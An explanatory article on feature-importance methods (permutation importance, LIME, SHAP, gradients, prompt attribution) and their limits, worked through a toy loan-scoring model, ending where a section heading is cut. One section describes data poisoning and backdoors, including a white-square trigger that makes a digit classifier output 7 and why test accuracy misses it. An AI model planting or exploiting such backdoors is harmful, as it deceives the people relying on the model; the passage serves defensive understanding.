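# Feature importance, model simplification and visualisation as explanations of deployed machine-learning models, and their limits

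## What is being explained, and for whom

A machine-learning model is a computer program that learns from data how to turn inputs into outputs, rather than following rules written by a programmer. Banks use such models to judge loan applications, hospitals use them to read scans, and security companies use them to detect malicious files. The rule a model learns is often too large for anyone to read. People who run a model or are affected by its outputs therefore rely on explanations of it, which may be scores for how much each input mattered, simpler versions of the model, or pictures of its behaviour. Researchers call the study of these explanations explainable AI or interpretable machine learning.

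### A refused loan

Lending is a common example in the field. A bank trains a model on the records of past borrowers (income, date of birth, address, debts, whether they repaid), and the model gives each new applicant a risk score between 0 and 1. In *The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study of what experts require of explanations under EU data-protection law, the bank lends if the score is below 0.5 and refuses otherwise. Under this rule, the bank would refuse an applicant who scored 0.794, a figure taken from *Solving the Black Box Problem* (Zednik, 2019), a philosophical paper on who needs to know what about such a system.

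The applicant wants to know the main reasons for the decision and what to change before applying again. In some countries the law requires the lender to give those reasons. The loan officer wants to know whether the model's recommendation is sound enough to act on. In *One Explanation Does Not Fit All*, a guide to explanation methods from IBM Research, Arya, Bellamy and colleagues (2019) suggest that the officer look at earlier applicants with similar profiles who got the same answer.

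An engineer who maintains the model needs to find what inside it turns a given input into a score, because otherwise there is no efficient way to repair it. An auditor may have little interest in a single applicant and need to know whether the model has learned to link a foreign place of birth with high risk across all applicants. The teller who types in the application needs to know only a little, such as, in Zednik's example, that the date of birth is entered as year, month, day.

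The bank's security team asks whether the model could misbehave in ways nobody has yet seen, perhaps because someone tampered with it. The British government's National Cyber Security Centre says in its guidance, *Machine learning principles*, that such a team should be able to explain a model's behaviour because this helps them spot anomalies, predict how the model will react to inputs unlike its training data, and decide where to put separate rules around its output.

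Zednik adopts the philosopher Paul Humphreys's idea that a system is opaque only relative to a particular person at a particular time. It is opaque to someone who does not know the facts about it that would explain what it does. The same model can therefore be clear enough for a bank teller but opaque to an auditor.

### What a trained model is, and why it is hard to read

Developers of a machine-learning model choose its general form and a learning procedure. The procedure, not the developers, sets the numbers inside the model (its parameters) by adjusting them until the model's outputs fit the training data well. A feature is one input that the model uses, such as income in the lending case, a word in a model that reads text, or a pixel in a model that classifies images.

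Some models remain easy to read after training. Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022), in *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning*, give an example with pupils in Portuguese schools, where grades run from 0 to 20. They predict a pupil's mathematics grade from the same pupil's grade in Portuguese:

predicted mathematics grade = 10.46 + 0.77 × (Portuguese grade − 12.55)

Both parameters have a plain meaning. A pupil with the average Portuguese grade, 12.55, gets a prediction of 10.46, and each further point in Portuguese adds 0.77. Anyone can work out a prediction by hand and see where it came from.

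The example then moves to a neural network with three layers, which uses all the available features. Each layer multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the products, applies a simple function to the sums and passes the results to the next layer. The average squared error on fresh data falls from 16.0 to 8.9, but a single weight can no longer be interpreted by itself. A high value for one weight in the first layer may raise the predicted grade, lower it or leave it unchanged, depending on all the other weights.

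Models built from decision trees can be hard to follow for a different reason, which is the number of trees. A decision tree is a sequence of yes-or-no questions (is the income below a certain figure? is there a missed payment?) that ends in an output. One small tree is about as readable as a model can be, but many models for tabular data combine the outputs of hundreds or thousands of trees. With a thousand trees of six questions each, tracing one applicant's score means following 6,000 simple questions and then working out how the thousand results combine. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a Bank for International Settlements paper for financial regulators, cites an estimate that people can follow only about seven rules at once.

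Secrecy is usually not the obstacle. The bank's engineers can print out every parameter, and Zednik points out that developers with that access are often the first to ask for an explanation.

### Kinds of explanation

A local explanation concerns a single output, such as this applicant's score of 0.794. A global explanation describes how the whole model behaves. The refused applicant needs a local explanation, while the auditor looking for discrimination mostly needs a global one. The loan officer may want both, because it is hard to judge whether one score is odd without knowing roughly how the model usually behaves.

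An explanation can come from the model itself or from a separate method. An interpretable model is small or structured enough for a person to follow its actual calculation, as with the formula for mathematics grades or a short decision tree. *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (2022) notes that a reader can take in the whole of a small tree, so the tree is itself a global explanation of every prediction it makes. A post-hoc explanation comes from a second method, applied after training to a model that was not built to be readable. If the bank's model consists of a thousand trees and the refusal letter names "low income" and "short credit history", a post-hoc method has probably derived those reasons from the model's behaviour.

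Some authors treat "explainable" and "interpretable" as synonyms. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues use "explainable" for why a model produced an output and "interpretable" for how it did so, and they mention an American standards document that reverses these definitions. When a bank or vendor promises "explainability", it is worth asking which meaning they intend.

### The model, the data and the world

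"Why was I refused?" can be a question about three different things.

An explanation of a lending model's decision can be about the model's calculation, such as which features moved the score and whether the score would fall if the income figure were higher. It can be about the data, such as whether past borrowers with low incomes repaid less often. Or it can be about the world, such as whether this person would fail to repay and what would cause it. The answers can easily differ. For example, the model might rely heavily on postcode because postcode was correlated with default in the bank's records, although moving house would not improve anyone's ability to repay.

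Chen, Janizek and colleagues draw part of this distinction in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020). They argue that an applicant refused by a bank needs an explanation that is true to the model, because the bank's model determines the decision. They contrast this with a biologist who trains a model on the gene activity of leukaemia patients to find out which genes affect the response to a drug. The biologist is more interested in the disease than in that particular model, since many others would fit the data about as well.

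In a health example from the same paper, Chen and colleagues trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist measurement, deliberately leaving out body mass index. Body mass index therefore has no influence on the model's output, but it is still informative in the data because it varies together with features the model does use. This may matter to an auditor, since a lender can remove a sensitive feature from its model and leave in others that carry much of the same information.

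Drawing conclusions about the world from the data takes a further step. The pupils' formula describes an association in these schools between good grades in Portuguese and good grades in mathematics. It doesn't show that extra Portuguese lessons would improve anyone's mathematics. Freiesleben and colleagues call studying the model for its own sake "model audit" and trying to learn about the world through it "scientific inference". They hold that, without further assumptions, scientific inference yields only associations.

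Some causes are missing from the data. If the applicant missed payments during an illness that is now over, and the bank's records have no column for illness, then no method that works from those records and the model can identify the illness as the reason. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) describes this as a restricted vocabulary, because an explanation algorithm can only use what the data represent.

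### Faithfulness

An explanation can make sense to the applicant and still be wrong about the model. "Your income was too low" is clear and believable even if income had nothing to do with the score. The field's term for accuracy about the model is faithfulness, which *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) defines as the extent to which an explanation accurately represents the model's behaviour for a particular input.

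If a researcher builds a toy model around a known rule, they can check whether an explanation is faithful by comparing it with that rule. The bank's model has no known rule to compare against. The only complete and correct account of the 0.794 is the full calculation, with all 6,000 questions, which nobody could read. Any explanation short enough to be useful leaves out nearly all of that calculation, and people can reasonably disagree about which omissions are acceptable. *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (Rawal, Delaney and colleagues, 2025) starts from the fact that a single prediction can have many competing and contradictory explanations.

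Researchers therefore use indirect tests. Two of the tests that Shanklin and colleagues analyse remove features from the input. Let s(x) be the model's score on the full input x, and suppose an explanation names a few features as the important ones.

- Sufficiency is s(x) minus the score when the model gets only the named features. A small difference counts in the explanation's favour, because those features were enough to produce the output.
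- Comprehensiveness is s(x) minus the score when the model gets everything except the named features. Here a large difference is good, because the output depended on them.

Suppose the bank's model gives 0.794 to anyone with a low income or a recent missed payment, and 0.2 to everyone else. Our applicant has both problems, but the explanation names only income. The tester removes a feature by replacing it with a harmless value. Removing the missed payment and keeping the low income leaves the score at 0.794, so the explanation passes the sufficiency test perfectly. Removing the low income instead also leaves the score at 0.794, because of the missed payment, so the explanation fails the comprehensiveness test completely.

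Both tests worked correctly. Low income was sufficient for the refusal but not necessary, and "the reason was income" doesn't specify which is meant. Shanklin and colleagues show that such tests can even rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. This rule is simple enough to inspect directly, but with a real model the tester has only the conflicting results. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on models that process text, makes a similar point. It calls faithfulness an open validation problem because nobody can observe the decision process directly and each proxy for it rests on its own assumptions.

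### Poisoned data and backdoors

The security team's question involves data poisoning, which means corrupting training data so that the trained model misbehaves. This is possible because the data determine the rule the model learns. Collecting, cleaning and labelling data is expensive, so organisations often use datasets from outsiders. The National Cyber Security Centre warns that whoever creates, processes or labels the data directly influences how the model behaves.

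Some poisoning makes a model worse at everything, whereas a backdoor is a planted misbehaviour that stays dormant until the input contains a certain pattern, called the trigger. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) introduced the idea with a toy model that recognises handwritten digits, and NIST (2025), the American standards institute, gives a small square of white pixels as an example of a trigger. Combining these examples, suppose someone adds a white square to the corner of some of the training images and labels all of those images "7", whatever digit they show. The model learns to recognise digits, but it also learns that a white square means 7. It then classifies an ordinary 3 as a 3, and a 3 with a white square in the corner as a 7.

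People usually check a new model by measuring its accuracy on test data, meaning examples not used in training. This works quite well for the cruder kind of poisoning, which makes the model worse at everything and so visibly lowers its accuracy, but it does not work for the backdoor. Suppose the test set has 10,000 ordinary images of digits, none with a white square. The model can classify them all correctly with its backdoor intact, because the test never includes the trigger. Even if one image contained the square, the mistake would lower accuracy by only a hundredth of a percentage point. As NIST notes, attackers have every reason to pick a trigger that is rare in normal use, so that performance stays normal and users do not become suspicious.

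A bank that trains its model on purchased records, or pays another company to train it, also cannot treat good results on past loans as evidence that the model has no backdoor.

### Scores, simpler models and pictures

People use the same three kinds of aid for all of these questions, from the applicant's to the security team's. Feature-importance methods give each feature a score for how much it mattered to one output or to the model overall; SHAP and LIME are the best-known methods for single outputs. Simplification replaces the model with something smaller, either by removing parts of it (pruning) or by training a simple "surrogate" model to copy its outputs. Visualisation shows the model's behaviour as a picture, such as a curve of the risk score against income or a heatmap of the pixels that counted most towards a "7".

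## How feature-importance scores are calculated

Two methods can both work correctly and still give different importance scores for the same model, because they measure different things. A small example makes it possible to compare them by hand. Suppose a bank's model adds up risk points from two features. A is 1 if the applicant recently missed a payment and 0 if not. B is 1 if the applicant has a low income and 0 if not. The model is

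f = 2A + B + 2AB

A missed payment adds 2 points, a low income adds 1, and an applicant with both problems gets 2 more. The output is therefore 0 for neither problem, 1 for a low income alone, 2 for a missed payment alone and 5 for both. Assume for now that each problem affects half of all applicants and that the two are independent, so all four combinations are equally common and the average output is 2. The applicant who wants an explanation has both problems and a score of 5.

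### Permutation importance

Permutation importance is a global score. To calculate it, an analyst measures a trained model's error on a set of records with their true outcomes, shuffles one feature's column so that each record gets some other record's value, and measures the error again. The rise in error is the feature's score.

Breiman introduced the procedure in *Random Forests* (2001) for a model made of many decision trees. Each tree learns from a random sample that leaves out some of the records. For each tree, Breiman shuffled one feature's values among the left-out records and had the tree classify them. He then compared the class that the most trees chose for each record with the true class. The feature's score was the percentage rise in the error rate. One of his datasets recorded how 435 members of the US Congress had voted on 16 issues, and the model had to tell Republicans from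 Democrats. Shuffling the votes on one issue tripled the error. A model that used only that issue had an error rate of 4.3%, about the same as with all 16.

Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, extended the idea to any kind of model by shuffling the inputs to the whole model instead of to each tree. They define a model's reliance on a feature as a ratio:

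model reliance = error with the feature's values switched ÷ ordinary error

A value of 1 means that scrambling the feature leaves the error unchanged, and a value of 2 means that scrambling doubles it. The value can fall below 1 if the model has a relationship backwards, so that random values cause less error than the real ones. The result of a single shuffle depends partly on chance, so Fisher and colleagues combine every record with every other record's value of the feature. For 1,000 records, that means 999,000 combinations. They also give a version that needs less computation, which splits the records in half and swaps values between the halves.

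The ratio can't be calculated if the bank's model predicts perfectly, because the ordinary error is then zero. Fisher and colleagues allow the difference between the two errors to be used instead. Replacing an applicant's value of A with another applicant's changes it half the time. When it does, the output moves by 2 points if B is 0 and by 4 points if B is 1, so the average squared error rises by ½ × (4 + 16)/2 = 5. The same calculation for B gives a rise of ½ × (1 + 9)/2 = 2.5. By this measure, a missed payment is twice as important as a low income.

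Some analysts instead train a second model without the feature and compare the two models' errors. Fisher and colleagues point out that this measures how much the training procedure depends on the feature, which can be very little if a related feature can replace it. Permutation importance describes a single trained model, and another model with the same accuracy may rely on different features. Fisher and colleagues therefore also calculate the highest and lowest reliance on a feature among all models of a given type that predict nearly as well.

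### LIME

A refused applicant needs feature-importance scores for one output, the refusal. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) to produce such scores. LIME submits inputs to the model and reads the outputs, so it needs no access to the model's internals.

1. Describe the input as a set of parts that a person would recognise. For a text these can be words, and for an image they can be patches of similar neighbouring pixels.
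2. Make many altered copies of the input by removing random selections of parts. A removed patch of an image turns grey.
3. Run the model on every copy and record the outputs.
4. Give each copy a weight of exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original and σ is a width that the user chooses. Copies close to the original count for more.
5. Fit a linear model to the weighted outputs, using at most K parts. Its coefficients are the scores.

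Ribeiro and colleagues choose the K parts with lasso, a form of regression that sets many coefficients to exactly zero. They then calculate the weights of those parts with ordinary least squares. The user gets a short list of the parts, each with a positive or negative weight.

In one example of LIME's use, a classifier separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism and got 94% of unseen posts right. For one post, LIME listed the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re" among the main reasons, though none of them is related to religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. The classifier had learned a quirk of the dataset that couldn't be detected from its accuracy score.

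The bank's two features allow only four possible copies. If the real applicant has a weight of 1, the copies with one problem removed have a weight of ¼ each, and the copy with both removed has a weight of 1/16, the best-fitting linear rule gives A a score of 3.6 and B a score of 2.6. If all four copies count equally, the scores are 3 and 2. As the weights of the altered copies shrink towards zero, the scores approach 4 and 3. Only the width σ differs between these cases; the model and the applicant stay the same. A user who isn't told the width cannot know which of these explanations they are seeing.

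Ribeiro and colleagues mention two other weaknesses. The model may curve so sharply around the input that no linear rule fits it, although the user can check for this by measuring how well the rule reproduces the model's outputs for the altered copies. The parts being scored can also be unsuitable for explaining the output. If a model labels sepia photographs as "retro", no list of patches can express the reason, because the colour covers the whole image.

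### SHAP

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), which is based on a method from game theory. Lloyd Shapley devised the method in 1953 to divide a payoff among players who earned it together. In SHAP, the players are the features, and the payoff is the difference between the output being explained and the model's average output. For our applicant, the difference is 5 − 2 = 3 points.

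We can imagine revealing the applicant's features one at a time and updating the expected output after each. v(S) is the average output when the features in the set S have the applicant's values and the rest are unknown.

- With nothing known, v = 2, the overall average.
- With only A known, the output is either 2 or 5, so v = 3.5.
- With only B known, the output is either 1 or 5, so v = 3.
- With both known, v = 5.

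Each feature gets credit for the change it causes when it is revealed, and that change depends on the order.

| Order | Credit to A | Credit to B |
|---|---|---|
| A first, then B | 3.5 − 2 = 1.5 | 5 − 3.5 = 1.5 |
| B first, then A | 5 − 3 = 2 | 3 − 2 = 1 |
| Average (the SHAP value) | 1.75 | 1.25 |

The two SHAP values add up to 3, which is the whole gap.

Each of these numbers is the sum of contributions from the model's terms. The term 2A is worth 1 on average and 2 for this applicant, so revealing A adds 1 in either order. Revealing B similarly adds 0.5 through the term B. The joint term 2AB is worth 0.5 on average, because only a quarter of applicants have both problems, and 2 for this applicant, which leaves 1.5 points to divide between A and B. Revealing the first feature raises the joint term's expected value from 0.5 to 1, since there is still an even chance that the other problem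 is absent. Revealing the second raises it from 1 to 2. Each feature comes first in one order and second in the other, so each gets (0.5 + 1)/2 = 0.75. The SHAP value of A is therefore 1 + 0.75 = 1.75, and that of B is 0.5 + 0.75 = 1.25.

For a model with d features, the SHAP value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (d − |S| − 1)! ÷ d! ] × [ v(S with i added) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S that doesn't contain i, and |S| is the number of features in the set. The first bracket is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. With two features it is always ½, as in the table.

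Lundberg and Lee prove that, among explanations that give each feature a score and add the scores up, only this formula has all three of the following properties. The scores and the average output must add up to the model's output. A feature that is absent from the input must get a score of zero. If the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination, its score must not fall.

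For a linear model whose features are independent, the formula reduces to the feature's weight times the difference between its value and its average. The earlier formula for mathematics grades has this form. For a pupil with 15 in Portuguese, the model predicts 0.77 × (15 − 12.55) = 1.89 points more than the average prediction of 10.46, and this difference is the SHAP value.

Because SHAP shares out the joint term between the features, SHAP values don't show whether a model has one. The model 3.5A + 2.5B − 1 has no joint term, yet it has the same average as the bank's model, gives our applicant the same 5 points and produces the same SHAP values. If the applicant's missed payment dropped off the record, this model would give 1.5 points and the bank's would give 1. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) prove a much more general version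 of this limit.

### Gradients and integrated gradients

The gradient of a model's output with respect to a feature is the rate at which the output changes when that feature changes slightly. Neural networks learn using gradients, so software to compute them already exists, and a single backward pass through the network gives the gradients for all features. If we let A and B vary continuously, the gradients of the bank's model are 2 + 2B for A and 1 + 2A for B. For our applicant, they are 4 and 3, the values that LIME approaches as its width shrinks.

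Gradients can give an important feature a score of zero. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function of one feature that rises from 0 to 1 as the feature goes from 0 to 1, and then stays flat. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, even though raising the feature from 0 to 2 changes the output from 0 to 1.

Their solution, integrated gradients, begins with a baseline input that stands for the absence of any signal, such as a completely black image. The method then moves in a straight line from the baseline to the real input and averages the gradients along the way:

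score of feature i = (its value − its baseline value) × (its average gradient along the line)

The scores should add up to the difference between the model's output at the input and its output at the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues find that 20 to 300 points along the line usually bring the total within 5% of that difference, and they advise developers to check the total each time. One of their models classified questions by the type of answer required. The scores showed that it treated the name "charles" as a sign of a yes-or-no question, which is an accident of its training data.

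With a baseline of A = B = 0 in the bank's model, the gradient for A rises steadily along the line from 2 to 4, averaging 3, and the gradient for B rises from 1 to 3, averaging 2. The scores are 3 and 2, which add up to the full 5 points. With a baseline of A = B = ½, the scores are 1.75 and 1.25, the same as the SHAP values.

Whether integrated gradients matches SHAP depends on the function. Sundararajan and colleagues compare them on min(x₁, x₂), the smaller of two numbers, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Integrated gradients gives all the credit to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller number at every point on the line between the baseline and the input. Shapley's method gives each feature half the credit, because raising either number alone leaves the minimum at 0. The researchers call the choice between these answers "somewhat subjective".

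The scores for our applicant's two features are as follows.

| Method | A | B | What the number measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation importance | 5 | 2.5 | Rise in squared error across all applicants when the feature is scrambled |
| LIME (weights 1, ¼, 1/16) | 3.6 | 2.6 | Slope of the linear rule that fits best near this applicant |
| SHAP | 1.75 | 1.25 | Share of the gap between this output and the average output |
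| Gradient | 4 | 3 | Rate of change of the output at this applicant's values |
| Integrated gradients from A = B = 0 | 3 | 2 | Share of the gap between this output and the baseline output |

All five methods rank A above B, but the gap between the two scores varies by method. Sarpong and Commey (2026) survey the local methods in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* and conclude that all of them depend on assumptions. They ask researchers to report the reference point and the other choices along with the scores.

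### What it means to remove a feature

Most models can't run with a value missing, so the SHAP software has to fill in values for the unknown features to calculate v(S). There are two main ways to do this.

- The interventional version keeps the known features fixed and fills in the rest from records drawn from the whole dataset.
- The conditional version fills in the rest only from records that share the known values.

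Sarpong and Commey note that the two versions agree only if the features are independent, as A and B have been so far. Suppose instead that half of the bank's applicants have both problems and the other half have neither. The average output is then 2.5, which leaves a gap of 2.5 to share out.

In the conditional version, learning that the applicant missed a payment also reveals the low income, so v rises straight to 5. The same happens if B comes first. Whichever feature comes first gets all 2.5 points, so averaging over the two orders gives each feature a SHAP value of 1.25. In the interventional version, v is still 3.5 with only A known and 3 with only B known, which gives SHAP values of 1.5 for A and 1 for B. Calculating these values involves running the model on a missed payment combined with a normal income, which no real applicant has. Combinations that do not occur in real data are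 called off-data inputs. The conditional version avoids them, but its equal scores do not show that the model gives more points for a missed payment than for a low income.

The difference is clearer for a feature that the model doesn't use, such as body mass index in the health example from Chen and colleagues. Its interventional score was zero, but its conditional score was nonzero because it was correlated with features the model did use.

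Chen and colleagues argue that the right version depends on the purpose, and they ran two experiments to support this. In the first, they trained a model on loans from an online lender and ranked each applicant's features with both versions. They then set up to ten features to their average values, one at a time from the top of the ranking. The predicted risk of default fell much faster with the interventional ranking. This was almost guaranteed, because for a linear model like theirs the interventional score is exactly the change in the model's output when a feature is set to its average. The second experiment was a fairer test, using real gene measurements from leukaemia patients and a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. The conditional ranking recovered more of the 40, because it spread credit to related genes that the model had not used.

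Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values using the conditional version, but they assumed independent features to make the calculation practical, which turns it into the interventional version. *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026) reports that the most common software packages use the interventional version, while *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes the conditional version as the standard one in the field. A chart labelled only "SHAP" could therefore show either version, but a chart from a popular package more likely shows the interventional one.

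The conditional version is also harder to calculate. With twenty features, there may be no other record that matches an applicant on ten of them, so the software has to estimate what such records would look like, and do so for every set of known features. The paper on tabular foundation models makes these estimates with models that other developers have already trained on many different tables.

A cruder variant fills in each unknown feature separately, so it also breaks the links among those features. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) warns that this creates even more inputs that don't resemble the data, but the analysts in its study rated this variant the clearest.

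### The cost of exact scores

An exact SHAP calculation for d features requires v(S) for all 2^d sets of features. That is about a million sets for 20 features and about a billion for 30. The interventional version also averages the model's output over many filled-in records for each set. With 100 such records and 20 features, explaining one applicant takes about 105 million runs of the model.

Sampling makes this manageable. The software picks a random record and a random order of the features, replaces the record's values one at a time with the applicant's, in that order, and measures how much the output changes at each step. One order of 20 features takes 21 runs of the model, so 1,000 orders take 21,000. The scores contain some random error, and halving it takes four times as many orders.

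Lundberg and Lee found a more efficient method, Kernel SHAP, which resembles LIME. It also fits a linear model to the outputs of altered copies, but it takes the weights from a formula:

weight of a set S = (d − 1) ÷ [ (number of sets of the same size) × |S| × (d − |S|) ]

This gives the most weight to sets with very few or nearly all of the features. The fit must also exactly match the average output when no features are known and the real output when all of them are known. With these weights, the coefficients are the SHAP values. For the bank's original model, A alone raises the expected output by 1.5 and B alone raises it by 1, for a total of 2.5, which is half a point short of the required 3. The two sets have equal weights, so the best fit splits the missing half point equally, giving 1.75 for A and 1.25 for B.

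TreeSHAP is a fast, exact method for models built from decision trees. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) introduced it with a running time proportional to T × L × D², where T is the number of trees, L the number of final outcomes ("leaves") per tree and D the depth. It is fast because many sets of features lead to the same leaf, so it can go down each tree once, tracking what proportion of all possible sets would end up at each leaf. At each question in the tree, it follows the applicant's answer if the feature is known; otherwise it follows both branches, weighting each by the share of training records that took it. For the bank's thousand trees of six questions, with 64 leaves each, this takes roughly 2.3 million steps, however many features the application form has.

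Filling in unknown features from the training records at each branch is an approximation with quirks. TreeSHAP software also offers an interventional version, and *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) notes that recent releases use it by default. Charts made with older and newer releases can therefore differ even if the model and the data are the same.

Another way to save time is to train a second neural network to predict the scores directly. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026) describes this approach, called FastSHAP, for models that answer questions about images, where an input can have thousands of pieces of text and image. After training, each explanation is quick to compute, but the scores are the second network's predictions and can be wrong.

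Explaining an output takes much more computation when the output itself requires many model runs. Wang and Jia (2026), in *EnsembleSHAP*, study a defence against malicious text in which a model classifies many random subsets of a message's words and the majority label wins. Each vote can take more than 1,000 runs, and LIME or SHAP may need a separate vote for each of more than 1,000 altered copies of the message, so one explanation can take over a million runs. Wang and Jia instead reuse the votes already collected for the original message. They score each word by how often the model chose the winning label for subsets containing it, which adds about 0.03 seconds. The scores preserve SHAP's ranking of the words, but an irrelevant word need not score zero, so the scores are useful only for comparing words with each other.

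### Attributing a language model's output to its prompt

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A prompt can contain hundreds of thousands of tokens. *From Heuristic Selection to Automated Algorithm Design* (2026) sorts the methods for scoring prompt tokens into four families. Three use methods described above: altering the prompt, fitting a simple model to the results, and using gradients. The fourth, decomposition, passes the output's score back through the network, layer by layer, to the prompt tokens.

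A language model outputs a whole text rather than a single number, as a loan model does, so the analyst must first decide what to explain. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) uses the probability of the full response and scores each prompt token by how much its presence raises that probability. This is difficult to calculate because it requires the probability of the response when one prompt token is unknown, and a language model only gives probabilities for what follows an unbroken text.

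The answer also becomes part of the input as the model writes. Suppose a model reads a loan file and writes, "The applicant missed two payments, so the bank should refuse." When it produces "refuse", it can draw on its own words "missed two payments" as well as on the file. An attribution for "refuse" may assign most of the importance to those words, which doesn't tell the applicant what in the file led the model to write them. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) uses the term "self-attribution fallacy" for treating such scores as an explanation in terms of the prompt. In its experiments, the same method applied to the same prompt and answer gave different attribution maps depending on what the analyst set out to explain.

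The analyst must also choose the units that receive scores. Scores for single tokens are hard to read in a long prompt, and a token often means little without its neighbours. *CafGa* (2025) presents a tool that lets users group words into their own units. The tool then removes or adds these units in order of importance and plots how the output changes, so users can see whether their grouping captures what the model responds to.

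Joint effects are common in language, where the effect of "not" depends on the word that follows it. SHAP splits such effects among the words involved, as it split the 2AB term. Methods that report them separately used to be limited to inputs of about 20 parts, because the number of combinations grows so fast. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) raised this limit to about 1,000. The method assumes that only a few combinations matter much, and it uses a technique from signal processing to find them without testing every combination. On long inputs, its scores reconstructed the model's outputs up to 20% better than scores for single parts. The method loses its advantage if many combinations matter at once.

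These methods require many runs of a large model, which is slow and, for a commercial model, expensive. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) avoids this by training a separate, smaller model to identify which sentences of a prompt fit best with a given part of the answer. The smaller model then produces explanations without further calls to the language model, so the method doesn't test whether removing an identified sentence from a particular prompt would have changed the answer.

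*How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) describes TokenShapley, which uses the language model's internal states instead. It compares the model's state at each token of the answer with its state at each token of the source text, calculates Shapley values from the closest matches, and adds up the positive scores within each passage. Only someone with access to these internal states can use it. It also assumes that a passage influenced the answer if their internal states are similar. This is plausible, but similarity is weaker evidence of influence than the result of removing the passage and running the model again.

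### From single outputs to a global chart

An auditor can build a view of the whole model from local scores, usually by calculating SHAP values for many records, dropping the minus signs and averaging the values for each feature. A bar chart then shows the average for each feature. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (2025) notes that practitioners commonly use these averages to decide which features to ignore.

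These are the SHAP values for all four types of applicant in the original example, where A and B are independent.

| Applicant | Output | SHAP value of A | SHAP value of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both problems | 5 | +1.75 | +1.25 |
| Missed payment only | 2 | +1.25 | −1.25 |
| Low income only | 1 | −1.75 | +0.75 |
| Neither | 0 | −1.25 | −0.75 |

Without the signs, A averages 1.5 and B averages 1, and the chart shows only these two averages. It doesn't show whether a missed payment raises or lowers the risk score, or that the two features have a joint effect. The table partly shows the joint effect, because a low income contributes +1.25 for an applicant who missed a payment and only +0.75 for one who didn't.

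Averaging also hides whether an effect is large but rare or small but common. Suppose one feature moves the scores of 10 applicants in 1,000 by 10 points each and barely affects the others, while a second feature moves everyone's score by 0.1 points. Both features average about 0.1, though the first may decide those ten applications and the second probably decides none. For this reason, *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) recommends a summary plot with one dot per record, where a few large effects appear as dots far from the rest.

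An average of SHAP values also differs from permutation importance, although both appear as bar charts titled "feature importance". The SHAP calculation doesn't use the true outcomes. If a model's scores depend heavily on a meaningless feature, such as the last digit of the application number, that feature gets a long bar in the SHAP chart. But its permutation importance on new applicants will be close to zero, because scrambling it makes the predictions no worse.

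## When features overlap, rankings become unstable

Features in real data often carry much of the same information. The radius, perimeter and area of a tumour all describe its size, and older people tend to have longer credit histories. Features that rise and fall together are called collinear, and a model can use one in place of another. Two models can therefore make the same predictions for every real person and still have completely different importance scores.

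### Two models that agree on every applicant

Suppose again that half of the bank's applicants have both a recent missed payment (A = 1) and a low income (B = 1), and that the other half have neither. One model calculates the risk score as 5A and another as 5B. Each model gives the first group 5 points and the second group 0, so no test on real records can distinguish them.

The table shows interventional SHAP values for an applicant with both problems. It includes two more models that also agree on every real applicant.

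| Model | Output at A = B = 0 | Output at A = B = 1 | Output at A = 1, B = 0 | SHAP value of A | SHAP value of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5A | 0 | 5 | 5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| 5B | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 2.5 |
| 2.5A + 2.5B | 0 | 5 | 2.5 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 15A − 10B | 0 | 5 | 15 | 7.5 | −5 |

As before, half of the runs with only A known combine a missed payment with a normal income, a combination that doesn't occur in the data. The four models differ only on such inputs, so these inputs account for all the differences between their SHAP values. In the last model, low income gets a score of −5, as if it made applicants safer, even though this model gives every real applicant the same output as the other models do.

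Less extreme versions of this happen in ordinary datasets. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) gives an example from census data, where filling in values can produce a record with both "never married" and "husband". *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) considers a feature created by multiplying two others. If those two are 2 and 3, the third has to be 6, but a value taken from another record will almost always be different.

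*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019) defends the interventional version by treating the question as a causal one about the model: what happens to the output if somebody sets this input to a certain value? Correlations between the inputs are then irrelevant, and (2.5, 0) is the right answer for 5A, which ignores B. This argument is convincing for a formula as short as 5A, but less so for a thousand trees, because the training data contained nothing to determine a sensible output for a missed payment with a normal income. The trees' output for that combination may be an accident of training, and it affects the explanation given to a real applicant.

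### Shuffling one of two duplicates

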